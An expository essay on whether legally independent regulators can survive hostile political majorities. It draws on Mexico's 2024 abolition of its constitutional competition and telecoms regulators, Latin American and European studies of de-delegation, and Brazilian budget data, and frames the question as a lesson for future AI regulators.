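# Can independent AI regulators survive hostile political majorities? The evidence from Mexico and Latin America

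## Independent regulators and how Latin America created them

An independent regulator is a public body of experts that makes binding decisions in one field, such as telephone tariffs, bank licences or mergers, without taking orders from ministers. Latin American governments created more than a hundred of them, most in the 1990s. Later governments weakened many of them, and in December 2024 Mexico abolished seven with one constitutional amendment. The question is what can protect such a body from a hostile majority, meaning a governing majority that wants to control, weaken or abolish it.

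The question now matters for artificial intelligence because testing and supervising AI systems requires staff who know the technology and stay long enough to compare this year's systems with last year's. Most proposals for an AI regulator would create one by ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal by the same simple vote that passed it. Mexico gave its competition and telecommunications regulators much stronger protection by writing them into the constitution, but that protection lasted eleven and a half years.

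### What independence consists of

Ferro and Roitman (2024), in *'Antifragile' regulators for developing countries?*, describe the classic model of an independent utility regulator. It sets tariffs, monitors service, settles disputes and imposes sanctions, and it has its own professional staff and funding. It arbitrates between consumers and producers, producers and unions, and current and future customers. Pipes and power lines last for decades, and Ferro and Roitman argue that regulators need some distance from current political disputes to build up knowledge of the sector.

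Governments also created independent regulators to reassure investors. A company that has bought a power grid cannot easily take its money out again, so a government facing an election can hold down tariffs with few immediate consequences. Investors know this, so they pay less or stay away. A regulator that decides on technical grounds, regardless of elections, makes the terms of the sale more credible. *Las agencias reguladoras en tiempos de populismo* (Dussauge Laguna, Lodge and Daza Vázquez, 2025), a comparison of eight Mexican agencies, lists this "credible commitment" to investors among the standard reasons for creating such agencies.

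The legal protections vary little from country to country. Fixed terms let members serve past the next election. Staggered terms end in different years, so no single government appoints the whole board at once. Removal protection allows dismissal only for stated causes, usually serious misconduct. A separate budget makes it harder for the finance ministry to cut funding to a regulator it dislikes. Technical requirements (a degree, years in the field, sometimes an exam) limit the candidates to people who could do the job.

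All of this is formal independence, the protection written into law. Actual independence is how far the body decides without political direction in practice, and a government can reduce it without changing the law. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues pair each legal protection with the move they would expect a populist president to make against it: nominating loyalists, delaying appointments, pressing members to resign "voluntarily", refusing budget requests, and publicly attacking the agency's expertise. Most of these moves need no new legislation.

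Mexico's energy regulator, the Comisión Reguladora de Energía (CRE), illustrates the gap. Energy Magazine reported that when senators asked CRE commissioner Escalante Benítez about the body's autonomy, the commissioner answered that the CRE was not fully autonomous, depended on the executive, and needed no more than its technical, operational and management autonomy. This was partly right as a description of the law, since the CRE did sit within the executive branch, but it was an odd answer from someone whose job was to regulate state-owned companies at arm's length.

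The CRE also shows why a regulator's loss of independence should be dated separately from its abolition. According to the Baker Institute's *From Market Guardians to Monopoly Keepers*, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had taken several steps against the energy regulators' autonomy years before he proposed, in February 2024, to abolish them. On that account, the constitutional amendment put existing practice into law. Dating the loss of independence from the abolition therefore puts it years too late, and counting the regulators that still exist in a region overstates how much independence is left.

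Legal texts alone can mislead in the same way. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, scores the governance arrangements of regulators in 46 countries and five network sectors, and found that those in Latin America tended to be robust compared with the OECD average. The scores are good evidence about the region's rules, but much weaker evidence about how its regulators behaved under pressure.

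### How the model spread

Costa Rica set up an electricity regulator in 1928, and in the 1920s the missions of the American economist Edwin Kemmerer encouraged several governments to found central banks and banking supervisors. Most independent regulators in the region came much later. *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Latin America* (Levi-Faur and Jordana, 2004) covers 19 countries and 12 sectors, from central banking to food safety. It counts 15 autonomous regulators in 1988, most of them in finance, and 134 in 2002, with the pace picking up from 1992. The 2002 total was almost 60 per cent of the 228 there would have been if every country had created one in every sector.

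After the debt crisis and hyperinflation, Latin American governments gave up on state-led industrialisation, opened their economies and sold state companies. The private owner of a city's only water network will overcharge unless somebody stops it, so governments created regulators as they sold the companies. Ferro and Roitman write that most countries imitated Britain, which had paired privatisation with new regulatory bodies in the 1980s.

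The imitation was incomplete. Many governments were privatising to cover budget deficits. Some regulators came from politics or had no experience of regulating, and they faced companies such as Suez and Endesa that had already been through several privatisations. In Argentina the government kept the power to grant licences, and companies that disputed a regulator's decision often took it to a ministry, although the executive was itself a party to the concession contracts.

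Levi-Faur and Jordana studied why so many countries created regulators at around the same time. For each country and sector without a regulator, they estimated the chance that one would be created in a given year. They then tested how that chance varied with three counts from the year before: how many other countries had a regulator in the same sector, how many other sectors in the same country had one, and how many regulators existed in total. All three mattered, and the first mattered most. For example, whether a country created a telecoms regulator depended more on how many other countries had one than on whether it already had a regulator for electricity.

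They distinguish learning, in which officials copy a policy after looking at its results, from emulation, in which officials copy it because others have it. They read their findings as some support for emulation. The inference is loose, because a count of earlier adopters doesn't show what officials had examined before deciding. But if it is right, many legislatures adopted the legal form before anyone in their own country had reason to defend it. The authors also warn that autonomy varied widely among the 134 bodies they counted, all of which were separate from a ministry, though some only barely.

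### Mexico's three legal ranks

Mexico at first kept pace with the rest of the region. Between 1992 and 1996 it created regulators for competition, energy and telecommunications, each attached to a ministry. Over the next two decades, under governments of different parties, the agencies generally gained autonomy, though some gained much more than others. Dussauge Laguna and colleagues describe how autonomous each was by about 2014.

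| Legal rank | Regulators | Relation to the executive | Control of own budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inside a ministry | CNBV, COFEPRIS, ASEA | Technical autonomy, under a ministry's administrative supervision | Limited |
| Coordinated energy regulator | CRE, CNH | Within the executive, at the rank of a ministry | Broad, under central government procedures |
| Constitutional autonomous body | COFECE, IFT | Outside the three branches of government | Full |

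The agencies inside ministries included the Comisión Nacional Bancaria y de Valores (CNBV), which regulates banking and securities, and the Comisión Federal para la Protección contra Riesgos Sanitarios (COFEPRIS), which regulates medicines and other health risks. In 2014–2015 the government added the Agencia de Seguridad, Energía y Ambiente (ASEA) to regulate safety and environmental risks in the energy sector. These agencies reach their own technical conclusions, while the parent ministry keeps administrative authority over everything else.

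The CRE and its counterpart for oil and gas, the Comisión Nacional de Hidrocarburos (CNH), left the supervision of the Energy Ministry in 2013–2014 and gained ministry-level rank. The constitution mentioned them but left the details to a statute. The Presidencia de la República (2019) summarised the statute's rules in a letter to the Senate: seven commissioners, seven-year terms ending in successive years, one possible renewal, and appointment by two thirds of the senators present. The renewal is a weak point because a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the president who will propose it. A related body, the Comisión Nacional de Mejora Regulatoria (CONAMER), works to improve the quality of regulation, and its remit later expanded from the federal government to the whole country.

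Constitutional autonomous bodies are separate from the executive, the legislature and the courts. Mexico developed them during its transition from one-party rule. The Wilson Center's *Reevaluating Autonomy* traces their spread from elections and human rights to the central bank, autonomous since 1994, and then to the national statistics institute in 2008. In June 2013 Congress extended the model to economic regulation with the Comisión Federal de Competencia Económica (COFECE), for competition, and the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), for telecoms and broadcasting. Both replaced offices attached to ministries.

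The amendment, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2013), contains nearly every standard protection for an independent regulator. Each body had seven commissioners, who served nine years and could not serve again. The heads of the central bank, the statistics institute and the education evaluation institute ran an exam for candidates and sent the president the three to five best for each vacancy. The president chose one, and two thirds of the senators present had to approve the choice. Removing a commissioner required the same two-thirds vote and a finding of grave misconduct. Recent ministers, governors and legislators could not apply. Each body controlled its own spending, wrote its own internal statute, and could challenge acts of the president or Congress before the Supreme Court.

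Two details of the design offered less protection than they appear to. The amendment staggered the first seven terms so that one ended each February from 2016 to 2022. A president who took office in December 2018 would therefore have four of the seven seats to fill by March 2022. Staggering of this kind delays a presidential majority on the board by a little over three years, and after that the remaining safeguards are the exam and the Senate. The appointment procedure was also incomplete. The Senate had thirty days to vote on a nominee, but the permanent rules set no deadline for the president to send one, so a president could leave a seat empty indefinitely.

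The political basis for this was the Pact for Mexico, a December 2012 agreement between the new president, Enrique Peña Nieto, and the main parties. El Cronista's *Peña Nieto va por una ley de medios* names four parties that backed the telecoms amendment: Peña Nieto's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), the National Action Party (PAN), the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) and the Green party (PVEM). The *Pacto por México* opens with the premise that no political force can impose its programme alone.

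The signatories of the Pact for Mexico promised less for regulators than the later reforms delivered. They agreed to give the competition authority power to break up monopolies (commitment 37), to reinforce the telecoms regulator's autonomy (40) and to strengthen the CNH by changing ordinary laws (58). Among these bodies, they expressly promised constitutional rank only to the information commission (83), which later became the Instituto Nacional de Transparencia, Acceso a la Información y Protección de Datos Personales (INAI).

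Commitment 40 also specifies that the telecoms regulator should be independent from the interests it regulates. The worry in 2012 was powerful companies at least as much as presidents. Firms had been escaping the regulator's decisions through *amparo*, a lawsuit for the protection of constitutional rights, and the 2013 amendment stopped them from suspending most decisions while a case was running. After Congress had approved the abolition, the Wilson Center's *President Sheinbaum's Telecommunications Recipe* explained the autonomous bodies as a response to the autocratic power of the Mexican presidency. That explanation fits the election authority and the central bank well, but COFECE and IFT were also meant to withstand powerful companies, which did little to prepare them for an attack from the government.

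### How Mexico amends its constitution

Putting a regulator in the constitution protects it only to the extent that the constitution is hard to change. In Mexico, Article 135 requires a supermajority of two thirds of the members present in Congress, then approval by at least 17 of the 32 legislatures of the states and Mexico City (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación, *Constitución Política de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2020). Because the rule counts only members present, absences reduce the number of votes needed. An amendment needs 86 votes in the Senate when all 128 members attend, but 80 when 120 do.

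*Artículo 135*, a legal commentary by Soberanes Fernández (2021), covers points the article omits. By custom each chamber votes separately, and the president has no veto. Lawyers still dispute whether courts may review the procedure of an amendment, but he treats it as settled that nobody can challenge its content. So although COFECE and IFT could take the president to the Supreme Court over a decree that encroached on their powers, they could not challenge the content of an amendment that abolished them.

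The amendment rule has not been much of an obstacle in practice. Soberanes Fernández counts 255 amending decrees up to the middle of 2019, about two and a half a year since 1917. Mexico's first federal constitution, of 1824, was far more rigid. One Congress examined a proposed amendment and only the next could adopt it, so an election came in between. Article 135 requires no such wait, so a coalition that wins two thirds of Congress and enough states can rewrite the constitution within weeks.

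The two-thirds threshold also protected commissioners at COFECE and IFT. Confirming a commissioner took two thirds of the senators present, and removing one also took two thirds. Each of these rules gave the opposition a veto while several parties shared the Senate, but a single coalition that held two thirds could meet all of them. The Green party backed the 2013 amendment as a partner in the Pact, then voted with the governing coalition for abolition in 2024, according to Energía Debate's *Aprueba Senado extinción de organismos autónomos*.

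## Why legislatures delegate power and when they take it back

A legislature that creates an independent regulator delegates decisions it could have made itself, often about prices that voters notice. Political scientists call the reverse de-delegation, which includes abolishing the regulator, cutting its powers or tightening controls over it. Scholars developed most theories in this field to explain why legislatures delegate, so each theory's implications for a regulator's survival have to be inferred.

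### Credible commitment

The political scientist Majone argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) that European governments, which had rarely delegated in the past, began doing so often because they had a greater need for credibility. A majority cannot bind the next one, so outsiders have reason to doubt any policy that takes longer than one term to work. Older explanations hold that legislators delegate because they lack expertise, though parliaments write tax law in minute detail, or because they want to save time or avoid blame for unpopular decisions. Majone sees merit in the last two motives, but neither explains the increase in delegation.

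His main example is investors' worry that a government will force tariffs down once the network is built. American cities regulated their own utilities through the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think the states did so because cities could not promise investors stable rules.

Majone argues that later governments keep the promise because breaking it would do them too much harm. He thought Europe's move to regulation was probably irreversible because of global competition and the fiscal discipline that monetary union imposed.

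The economist Spiller is more cautious about regulators in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*. He explains why many developing countries had sold factories but few had sold utilities. Unlike many factories, a telephone network cannot switch to other products or to exports, and its customers are one country's voters, so buyers want safeguards before they invest. An independent regulator is only one possible safeguard, and one with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes. Chile wrote a detailed electricity law before selling its companies, so investors could watch the rules at work while the state still owned the firms. Jamaica put its promises in a telephone licence, though Spiller warned that the guaranteed return was high enough to tempt a later government to renegotiate. Argentina sold its telephone network without a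 proper regulatory structure, and only three outside investors wanted the companies.

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller 1994) extended the comparison to telecoms in five countries: Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Privatised companies could perform well under many kinds of regulatory procedure, as long as something kept the government from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment would not happen, and establishing the restraint sometimes required inflexible rules.

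So the theory predicts that a government in need of private investment will keep some restraint on itself, but that restraint need not be an independent regulator. It could be a contract that courts enforce. A government that prefers state companies loses much less by abolishing the regulator. The British evidence has a similar limit, because the case that matters for Mexico is a long-term change of government. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) found that commitment survived turnover among regulators and officials "so long as changes in government are not long-term".

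### Political insurance

The American political scientist Terry Moe traces the design of agencies to politicians' fear of losing office. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes his remark that a group in power can design whatever agency it likes but "does not own what it creates", since control passes to whoever governs next. Today's winners therefore write detailed statutes, hire professionals who will guard their own autonomy, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role. The same rules constrain them while they remain in office, and can produce an oddly designed agency. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Moe wrote that the structure of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission was "a means of political attack and defense".

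Lewis (2004) raises an objection to both theories in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Legislators insulate an agency because they fear an election will bring in new people, but the new people can repeal the insulation. Moe replies that American laws are hard to undo because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a change. He and his co-author Caldwell accept that insulation fails in parliamentary systems, where one party usually controls both government and legislature. By the same reasoning, it should also fail in a presidential system once one coalition controls every institution that could block a repeal.

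Lewis found in earlier work that close to 60 per cent of US agencies created since 1946 had ended, and that electoral turnover sharply raised the rate. In his 2004 article, which covers agencies created between 1946 and 1997, those insulated from the president lasted significantly longer than the others. He attributes this to insulation's effect on policy rather than to the legal barrier itself. Insulation keeps out the president's influence, so the agency's policies stay close to what the median member of Congress wants, and Congress has little reason to close it. This protection depends on the legislature disagreeing with the president. If the president's party holds the legislature and follows the president's lead, an agency that resists the president displeases both.

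De Figueiredo's contribution was to let electoral uncertainty vary. In his model, two groups compete for office over an indefinite series of terms, and whichever governs can dismantle the other's programmes or leave them alone. Unpredictable elections make mutual restraint easier to sustain, because each side expects the other to govern before long. When one side is very likely to keep winning, only its weaker rival insulates the programmes it creates. De Figueiredo contrasts the postwar United States with Japan, where the Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 to 1992. This is a game-theoretic result illustrated with two American cases, so it shows how the motive would work but not how strong it is.

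A party has less reason to protect itself with an independent regulator when it is unlikely to lose power. A party with an even chance of losing each election can expect to spend two of the next four terms in opposition, where the regulator would shield it from its rivals. If its chance of losing is only 5 per cent, it can expect to spend a fifth of one term there. But the regulator constrains it in every term it governs, whatever its prospects. A party that expects to keep winning is therefore accepting those constraints in return for protection it will probably never need. It might still keep the regulator to reassure investors, or because it misjudges its prospects, but self-protection gives it little reason to.

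Mexico's parties faced competition when they signed the Pact for Mexico, since none could govern alone. That is close to the textbook condition under which parties delegate power as insurance against losing it.

### Veto players

Veto-player theory, which the political scientist George Tsebelis developed in the 1990s, holds that existing policy lasts longer when more actors must agree to change it and when their preferences are further apart. The usual corollary is that countries with many veto players keep their promises but adapt badly. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (2010), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, disputes this, using repeated game theory to argue that some countries can be both more credible and more adaptable than others. If that is right, credibility and adaptability depend on politicians' habits of cooperation as well as on the number of veto players.

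Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, apply similar reasoning to unelected bodies in general. Some are "trustees", whose creators can overrule them only by consensus or unanimity. Most important international courts are trustees. An ordinary regulator is an "agent", because a simple majority can change its mandate. The difference in protection narrows under a minority government or a quarrelling coalition, because nobody can then assemble even a simple majority against the regulator.

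Only a constitutional amendment could abolish COFECE and IFT. But if one disciplined coalition controls both chambers of Congress and enough state legislatures to pass an amendment, those legislatures always agree and so count as a single veto player. The constitution then protects a regulator about as well as an ordinary law would.

### How often European governments took power back

Much of the evidence on what happens after delegation comes from western Europe, and it is fairly reassuring. Thatcher (2002) found that regulators there had considerable protection from party politics and that their members had considerable security of tenure. Thatcher (2005), in *The third force?*, asked why politicians so rarely used their power to cut regulators' budgets and responsibilities. Perhaps politicians controlled regulators by other means, leaving the regulators little real autonomy, or perhaps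 they found that autonomy useful enough to tolerate.

*National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher 2022) is the most detailed study. It covers every known attempt to cut the powers of electricity and telecoms regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2000 and 2020, and draws on interviews with senior officials. Politicians often attacked regulators. Household electricity prices rose by a third on average after 2008, and several governments took back control of tariffs. Telecoms prices fell over the same period, yet governments cut telecoms regulators' powers too, often to protect national companies such as Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom.

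Few of these cuts lasted. Rangoni and Thatcher list fourteen that did not, of which governments abandoned three, designed four to be temporary and later reversed seven. Meanwhile, regulators gained new powers in areas such as open internet rules and cross-border energy trade. No government abolished a regulator outright.

Spain merged several regulators into one in 2013 and used the merger to cut short the terms of the telecoms regulator's head and a board member, both appointed by the previous government. The same law made the energy regulator's budget depend on state approval, and the study records no reversal of this change.

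Rangoni and Thatcher credit the European Union for much of the regulators' resilience. National parliaments could have cut their powers by simple majority, but EU law requires independent regulators and the European Commission can take a government to court. Spain returned tariff powers to its energy regulator in 2019, two decades after taking them, because the Commission had opened a case against Spain. Germany's energy regulator stayed neutral when parliament took over much of its tariff-setting, but the cut was still undone after the EU's court ruled against Germany in 2021. In Britain, by contrast, cuts were rare for domestic reasons. All five countries in the study belonged to the EU for nearly the whole period, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

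Latin American regulators have no European Commission to appeal to, so Turkey may be a closer comparison than EU member states. Rangoni and Thatcher summarise Isik Ozel's research on a backlash there, in which politicians attached regulators directly to ministries and gave ministers authority over the regulators' decisions.

These findings all concern changes in the law, but politicians can also disable a body while leaving its legal powers in place, which Thatcher and colleagues call "de facto de-delegation". The Trump administration blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until it could no longer function. Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe refused to appoint judges to a southern African regional court, with the same result. Thatcher and colleagues expect politicians to use such methods more often when changing the law is difficult and the informal route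 is easy. A constitutional guarantee therefore gives a president who cannot abolish the regulator more reason to empty its board.

### The challenge from populist governments

Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, object that the European findings barely cover populist rule. Populist leaders claim a direct bond with the people, so in their view an expert body that can say no to the leader is illegitimate whatever it decides. In Majone's account, a government weighs an attack on a regulator against the investment it would lose, but a populist government may see a public fight with unelected experts as a gain in itself.

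The paper also argues that such attacks succeed partly because the regulatory state was "never fully embedded beyond elite policymaking circles". Courts and central banks have built reputations, but few people outside the industry know what a telecoms commission does or would protest if it disappeared. Businesses are unreliable allies because some want stable rules while others benefit from a friendly government.

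Yesilkagit and colleagues set out a research agenda, so much of this is still hypothesis. They describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary placed regulators under direct government oversight, and how the Law and Justice party in Poland weakened checks on the executive, including regulators. Both countries are EU members, so EU law cannot always have been enough to protect regulators. They also expect populists to prefer redirecting a regulator to abolishing it, by appointing loyalists, cutting its budget and transferring its tasks elsewhere. Mexico's outright abolition of regulators goes further than their typical case.

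The populist complaint has a more serious version. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether people could ever give authority to superintelligent AI, Rost (2026) observes that delegation works because a legislature can monitor the body it empowers and take the power back. A regulator that no majority could ever remove would not meet the second condition. Majone's remedy was to strengthen accountability without reducing independence. On either view, legal protection should make repeal slow and difficult but let a persistent majority eventually get its way.

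### A survival calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much protection a higher legal rank could add. Suppose that each term of government has the same probability, p, of producing a majority that both wants to repeal the regulator and can, and that such a majority always does so. If terms are independent, the regulator survives n terms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let p be 0.20 for a regulator that rests on an ordinary law, and 0.05 for one that only a constitutional amendment can remove.

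| Terms of government | Ordinary law (p = 0.20) | Constitutional rank (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Constitutional rank roughly doubles a regulator's chance of surviving four terms, from about 0.41 (0.8⁴) to about 0.81 (0.95⁴). Even with that protection, a regulator has about a one-in-three chance of disappearing within eight terms.

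The formula assumes that elections are independent, which is not true when one party is dominant. Voters who gave a party a large majority are likely to do so again, and the party can use its time in office to entrench itself. Suppose the risk to the constitutional regulator is 0.05 in the first term, then rises to 0.50 in each of the next three because a hostile party has become dominant. Its chance of surviving all four terms is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.12. It still has constitutional rank, but it is now much less likely to survive than an ordinary-law regulator in a competitive system.

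Counting surviving regulators can also mislead when majorities persist from term to term. In a hypothetical group of a hundred countries with constitutional regulators, five have a hostile supermajority for all four terms and the other ninety-five never have one. The probability of a hostile supermajority in any one term is still 0.05, but ninety-five regulators survive all four terms, compared with about eighty-one if the risk were independent in each term. The other five fall in the first term. A long record of survival under competitive politics is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a dominant party.

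The constitutional figure is too favorable for two further reasons. First, the ability and the desire to repeal probably go together, because a coalition with two thirds of Congress is also the one least worried about losing office. Second, the calculation counts only repeal. A president who can leave seats empty or underfund a regulator needs no supermajority, so the yearly threat to the regulator's actual independence may be much the same whether the constitution or a statute creates it.

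### Predictions that the Latin American record can test

- If governments keep regulators to reassure investors, regulators should last longest where the state still needs private money, and fall first where the government favours a state company. Regional statistics, which the next section covers, offer one test.
- If parties keep regulators as insurance, attacks should follow a change in how long a party expects to govern. A party that has the votes for abolition but faces a close election should hold back. On a pure count of vetoes it would go ahead, so such a case would help to separate the two theories.
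- If vetoes decide the matter, a constitutional regulator should fall only once a single coalition holds every vote it needs, and fairly soon after that. The Mexican votes of 2024 are the obvious place to look.
- A hostile government without those votes should turn to vacancies, budget cuts and loyal appointments, and should lean on them most against the regulators with the strongest legal protection.
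- If Yesilkagit and colleagues are right about weak public support, a regulator with organised defenders outside its industry should be harder to abolish than an equally protected one without them.

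## What regional statistics show about independence on paper and in practice

The theory of credible commitment holds that governments make regulators legally independent to reassure investors, so regulators of privatised industries should have the most legal independence. Pavón Mediano (2020), in *Agencies' formal independence and credible commitment in the Latin American regulatory state*, tested this on 104 regulators in eight countries and 13 sectors and found no significant link between privatisation and legal independence.

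### Which regulators got strong legal protection

Studies of formal independence start from the statute. A researcher usually asks a list of questions about it (how long the head's term is, who can dismiss the head, who sets the budget), scores each answer from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared 17 western European countries and seven sectors to test two motives for granting independence, credible commitment and political insurance.

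Pavón Mediano's results count against the first motive in Latin America. Utility regulators were no more likely to be independent than other economic regulators, even though the theory applies best to utilities. Neither opening to trade nor vulnerability to international pressure made a significant difference, which fits poorly with the common account that foreign lenders pushed governments into creating strong regulators.

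A less damaging explanation may be imitation, which got some support from Levi-Faur and Jordana's figures on the spread of regulators. Legislators who copy a standard statute will give the mining and electricity regulators much the same clauses, whether or not the state has privatised any mines. Privatisation could then have been a reason to create regulators and still have had no effect on how independent the law made them.

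Democratisation and a larger number of veto players did go with stronger legal independence. Studies of rich countries had found that veto players and independent regulators substitute for each other. A government that needs several parties' consent to change a law already looks reliable, so it has less need of an independent regulator. In Latin America the two occurred together, which Pavón Mediano takes to mean that governments there rely on both to make their promises believable.

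This makes the survival of regulators harder to interpret. If the best-protected regulators are in countries where repeal is difficult anyway, a long-lived one may have survived mainly because the legislature was divided, with little help from its statute. We can only separate the two explanations when the vetoes disappear and the statute stays, as happened in Mexico. The sample is also effectively smaller than 104 regulators, because veto players and democratisation are features of whole countries. On these questions it amounts to eight countries, plus changes within each country over time.

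### Terms on paper and time in office

A score based on the statute does not measure what happens after the president appoints an agency head. *Delegation, presidential regimes, and Latin American regulatory agencies* (Jordana and Ramió, 2010) compares how long the heads of telecoms and financial regulators served with the fixed terms in the law. Actual tenure differed from the legal terms because heads systematically resigned early.

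Legal protection against removal does little to prevent these departures, because regulators are free to resign and a minister can encourage them to, for example by offering a better post or through a hostile press campaign. Suppose the law gives agency heads six-year terms, presidents serve four years, and every head resigns when a new president takes office. No head would complete a term and courts would have no dismissals to review, but the statute would still get the highest score for tenure protection.

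Jordana and Ramió also examined what made fixed terms hold. Delegation was somewhat less effective where presidents had stronger legislative powers. Presidents found it harder to give allies the top posts in agencies with more organisational strength. Telecoms regulators had slightly weaker rules than financial ones and also did worse in practice, although the theory would predict the firmest promises in telecoms. Age may be part of the reason, since the region's oldest regulators were mostly in finance, and by the 1990s some of them had staff and routines that a new telecoms office lacked.

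Time in office is only a rough measure of independence, however. Some heads leave for better-paid jobs in the industry they regulate, which is a different kind of problem. And a head who does whatever the ministry asks may well serve a full term, so long tenure can signal obedience. Looking at when heads leave helps a little. Economists who study central banks count how often a governor leaves within months of a change of government, because those departures are more likely to be political.

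Pacheco's (2021) master's dissertation, *Autonomia das Agências Reguladoras*, compared law and practice in ten Brazilian federal agencies between 1997 and 2020. One index scored the agencies' legal rules, and the other measured political interference through director turnover, empty board seats and budget freezes. Pacheco combined these using principal component analysis, which weights indicators by how they move together, so the researcher does not have to choose the weights. Legal autonomy was high on average, but the two indices matched only weakly. The health regulator, Anvisa, ranked as the most open to outside pressure.

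The interference index also has a problem, since seats can stay empty through neglect or because a president wants a weak board. But the two studies agree, and their results fit the conclusion of Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

### What telecoms users gained

When a government weakens a regulator, it loses any benefits of the regulator's independence. Economists have tried to estimate these benefits for telecoms in Latin America and the Caribbean, usually by testing whether more people had a connection where the regulator was more independent.

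*The degree of commitment to regulator independence* uses data for 23 countries between 1990 and 2004. It combines legal scores with measures of independence in practice, especially how far governments could commit themselves to preserving it. Independence improved the sector's performance, and legal scores alone appeared to understate the gain.

Suppose, for example, that independence in practice adds ten connections per hundred people, but half of the regulators with strong statutes take orders from a minister. If no regulator with a weak statute is independent, comparing strong statutes with weak ones will show a gain of only five, because the strong-statute group includes regulators that are not independent.

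Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, also covered 23 countries and similarly say that legal indices may give a partly distorted picture. Their combined measure had a positive and significant effect on the spread of both older and newer telecoms networks. In a later paper, *Independent regulators* (2013), they surveyed the literature, added data on the vulnerability of telecoms regulators up to 2010, and called the effect on the spread of networks positive and significant "but modest".

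Trillas and Montoya arrived at this modest figure after trying to correct for reverse causation and hidden common causes. A country with a competent government may both respect its regulator and have more telephones, without the first causing the second. The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the number of telephones only through the regulator's independence. Good instruments are rare, and Trillas and Montoya write that theirs are far from perfect. They add that quantitative methods can measure independence in practice only superficially.

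If the gain is modest, it weakens one part of Majone's argument, the claim that governments keep their promises to regulators because breaking them would hurt the government too much. Voters are unlikely to notice slightly slower growth in phone connections, and they may never link it to a resignation at the telecoms commission. Investors may notice sooner, but phone connections measure their reaction only indirectly. The estimate also comes from a fast-growing industry, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of an electricity or competition regulator.

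### Brazil's budgets

A government can also weaken a regulator through its budget. In *Incredibly committed?*, Cunha and Silva (2024) examined 22 years of budget data and found that Brazil's federal agencies had become steadily more embedded in the state, until austerity began to endanger the process in 2016. This contradicts critics who had long described the agencies as permanently unstable, above all under the left-wing presidents who governed from 2003 to mid-2016, whom the critics considered hostile. In a conference version, *Assessing De Facto Autonomy in the Brazilian Regulatory State*, Cunha and Silva report rising trends in all four budget categories they tracked.

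In 2019, after more than a decade of drafts, Brazil passed a general law on regulatory agencies. It defines them by the absence of hierarchical subordination, by fixed terms for directors, and by decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. In *As agências reguladoras brasileiras no século XXI*, Cunha and Goellner (2020) argue that the agency model had gone from novelty to normality, which they suggest shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to question it. They don't claim that the law had secured the agencies' autonomy, only that governments of both left and right kept funding them.

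Rising budgets are fairly good evidence that nobody was trying to underfund the agencies. They are weaker evidence of independence, because a president may willingly fund an agency that follows orders.

Over the last decade, by contrast, the resources of Brazil's federal agencies shrank. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Can Regulators Do More with Less?* (2026) presents figures that researchers at FGV Law Rio compiled from the annual reports of all 11 agencies and Senate budget data. Between 2015 and 2024, spending fell nearly 30 per cent after inflation, from R$7.0 billion to R$4.9 billion, and staff numbers fell from 11,175 to 9,483. The share of legally authorised posts that were vacant rose from 21.3 to 28.7 per cent, and reached 65.5 per cent at the mining agency. The last broad recruitment for technical careers before 2024 was in 2008. Over the same years, Congress gave the agencies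 new duties, including sanitation and compulsory impact analyses.

Salaries are hard to cut quickly, so other spending took most of the loss. For three agencies, the figures for total spending and payroll's share of it are enough to calculate the split.

| Agency | Total spending, 2015–2024, after inflation | Payroll | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTT (land transport) | −53% | −26% | −61% |
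| ANP (oil and gas) | −44% | −10% | −61% |
| Ancine (film) | −35% | −14% | −53% |

"Everything else" includes inspections, laboratories, training and computer systems. By 2024 the oil regulator had 5 per cent more staff than in 2015 but about two fifths as much money to spend on these things.

The oil regulator's own revenue did not protect it. *A situação das Agências Reguladoras* (Saboia, 2024), a presentation by its director general to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, shows that the agency had collected about R$1.6 billion in 2024 against a budget of about R$450 million. Part of that income came from bonuses that companies pay when they sign concession contracts. The government decides how much of the income the agency may spend.

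The government makes many of the cuts by freezing money that Congress has already approved, which Brazil's fiscal responsibility law provides for when revenue falls short of targets. *Parecer na Indicação nº 044/2025* (Castro Junior, 2025), an opinion for the Brazilian lawyers' institute, examines a bill that would exempt agency spending funded by the agencies' own revenue, inspection fees or dedicated funds. The case for the bill is almost the same as the argument for credible commitment. At a committee meeting on 16 June 2026, a speaker argued that an investor in a thirty-year road concession is buying "an institutional promise" (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026).

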